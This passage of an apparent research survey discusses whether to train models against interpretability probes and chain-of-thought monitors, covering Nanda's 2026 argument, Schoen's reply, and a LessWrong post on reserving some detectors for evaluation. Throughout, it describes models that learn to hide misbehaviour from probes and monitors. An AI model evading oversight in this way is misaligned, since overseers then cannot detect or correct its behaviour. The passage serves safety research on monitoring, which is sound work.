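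Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed. Reward can strengthen an undetected plan the system has tried, but it can't directly rewrite the system's beliefs to create one. Prediction training keeps those beliefs consistent with what the system observes. He doesn't claim the design is safe, and thinks it might prove unworkable.

His examples from human behaviour show another indirect route. Someone who finds eye contact overwhelming may learn to avoid it and to direct their attention in ways that prevent the reaction. They can still understand that another person is angry, but knowing this no longer produces the same feeling. The connection from their beliefs to their desires weakens, even though the beliefs remain accurate.

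### Nanda's case for research

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, objects to treating all methods that use model internals in training alike. These methods include differentiating through a probe, using its score as a reward, changing activations directly during training, and doing any of these while regularly retraining the interpretability tool. He argues that researchers need to find out which ones work and what they break, but he doesn't claim that developers should use them on frontier models now.

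Internal signals might help with goals that are hard to specify through behaviour. A designer may want a model to do the right thing for the right reason, or to behave well even when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Output alone may not distinguish such a model from one that behaves well with a bad motive. Nanda also points out that all training uses imperfect substitutes for what designers want. He sees no fundamental reason to always accept training on behaviour but always forbid training on internal activity.

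He thinks some uses are easier than others. If a model can succeed only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If the model can learn another good solution almost as easily, the probe only needs to be hard enough to defeat that the model learns the other solution instead. Goodfire describes a similar aim as not fighting gradient descent.

Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain during the run, perhaps every 100 steps. A model trained against one fixed probe may still have activations that a new probe could read. If developers keep training against new probes, they may produce a model whose activations are hard for any probe to read. Nanda acknowledges that retraining the probe probably changes the model more effectively in the short run.

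Bronson Schoen replied that what matters is whether developers still have an independent detector. When they train on behaviour, they can check the written reasoning, and if they also train on the reasoning, they can check the activations. If they train on the activations too and the probe stops detecting the problem, they may only have taught the model to hide it from the probe. Schoen fears that companies will use a method that seems to solve cheating without first showing that their remaining detectors still work.

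Nanda answers that several kinds of detector can be built on a model's activations. Training might break a linear probe but leave a non-linear one intact, or break probes for one concept but not another. He says researchers should measure these effects before banning a potentially useful method.

A commenter on his post challenged the usual ranking of the two channels and expected the reward channel to be worse. The commenter reasoned that differentiating through one probe may only stop that probe from working, while reinforcement learning might teach the model a way of thinking that also evades other probes. The reward channel could therefore be worse even if it takes longer to defeat the original probe, and a designer who measures only how long that probe survives would miss the difference.

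Nanda's open questions include how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients, and whether a new probe would still work afterwards. Neither Goodfire's test nor *Steering RL Training* answers the commenter's objection. Goodfire used the original probes on the trained model, and *Steering RL Training* didn't compare a probe on the model in training with one on a frozen copy.

### Keeping some measures out of training

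*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that developers should probably train on some imperfect measures of good behaviour but reserve others for evaluation. Once a model has been trained on a measure, a good score on it is weak evidence of good behaviour, because any remaining bad behaviour is likely to be the kind it misses.

The post discusses Matt MacDermott's example of a developer with 1,000 ideas for training a model, of which 100 would produce an aligned model and 900 a misaligned one. The developer has a test that passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to get around it.

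If the developer adds the test to every training run, nearly all the models learn to pass, so a passing model still has about a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If the developer leaves the test out of training and discards models that fail, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass, so a passing model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. The 50 per cent figure assumes that the developer chooses each new idea independently, because adjusting a failed model until it passes would be a slow way of training against the test.

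The April post therefore recommends considering how closely the errors of different measures are related. Suppose the developer has a second test with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first test's, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass both, and the chance that a model that passes both is aligned rises to 90 per cent. If both tests make errors on exactly the same models, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

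If developers have trained against one probe, a new probe trained after the run would probably fall somewhere between these cases. It can find a different direction in the activations, but it may miss the same things as the older probe if both learned from the same labels. Tests of behaviour in new situations would be less likely to miss those things, provided the developer has kept the tests out of training and model selection.
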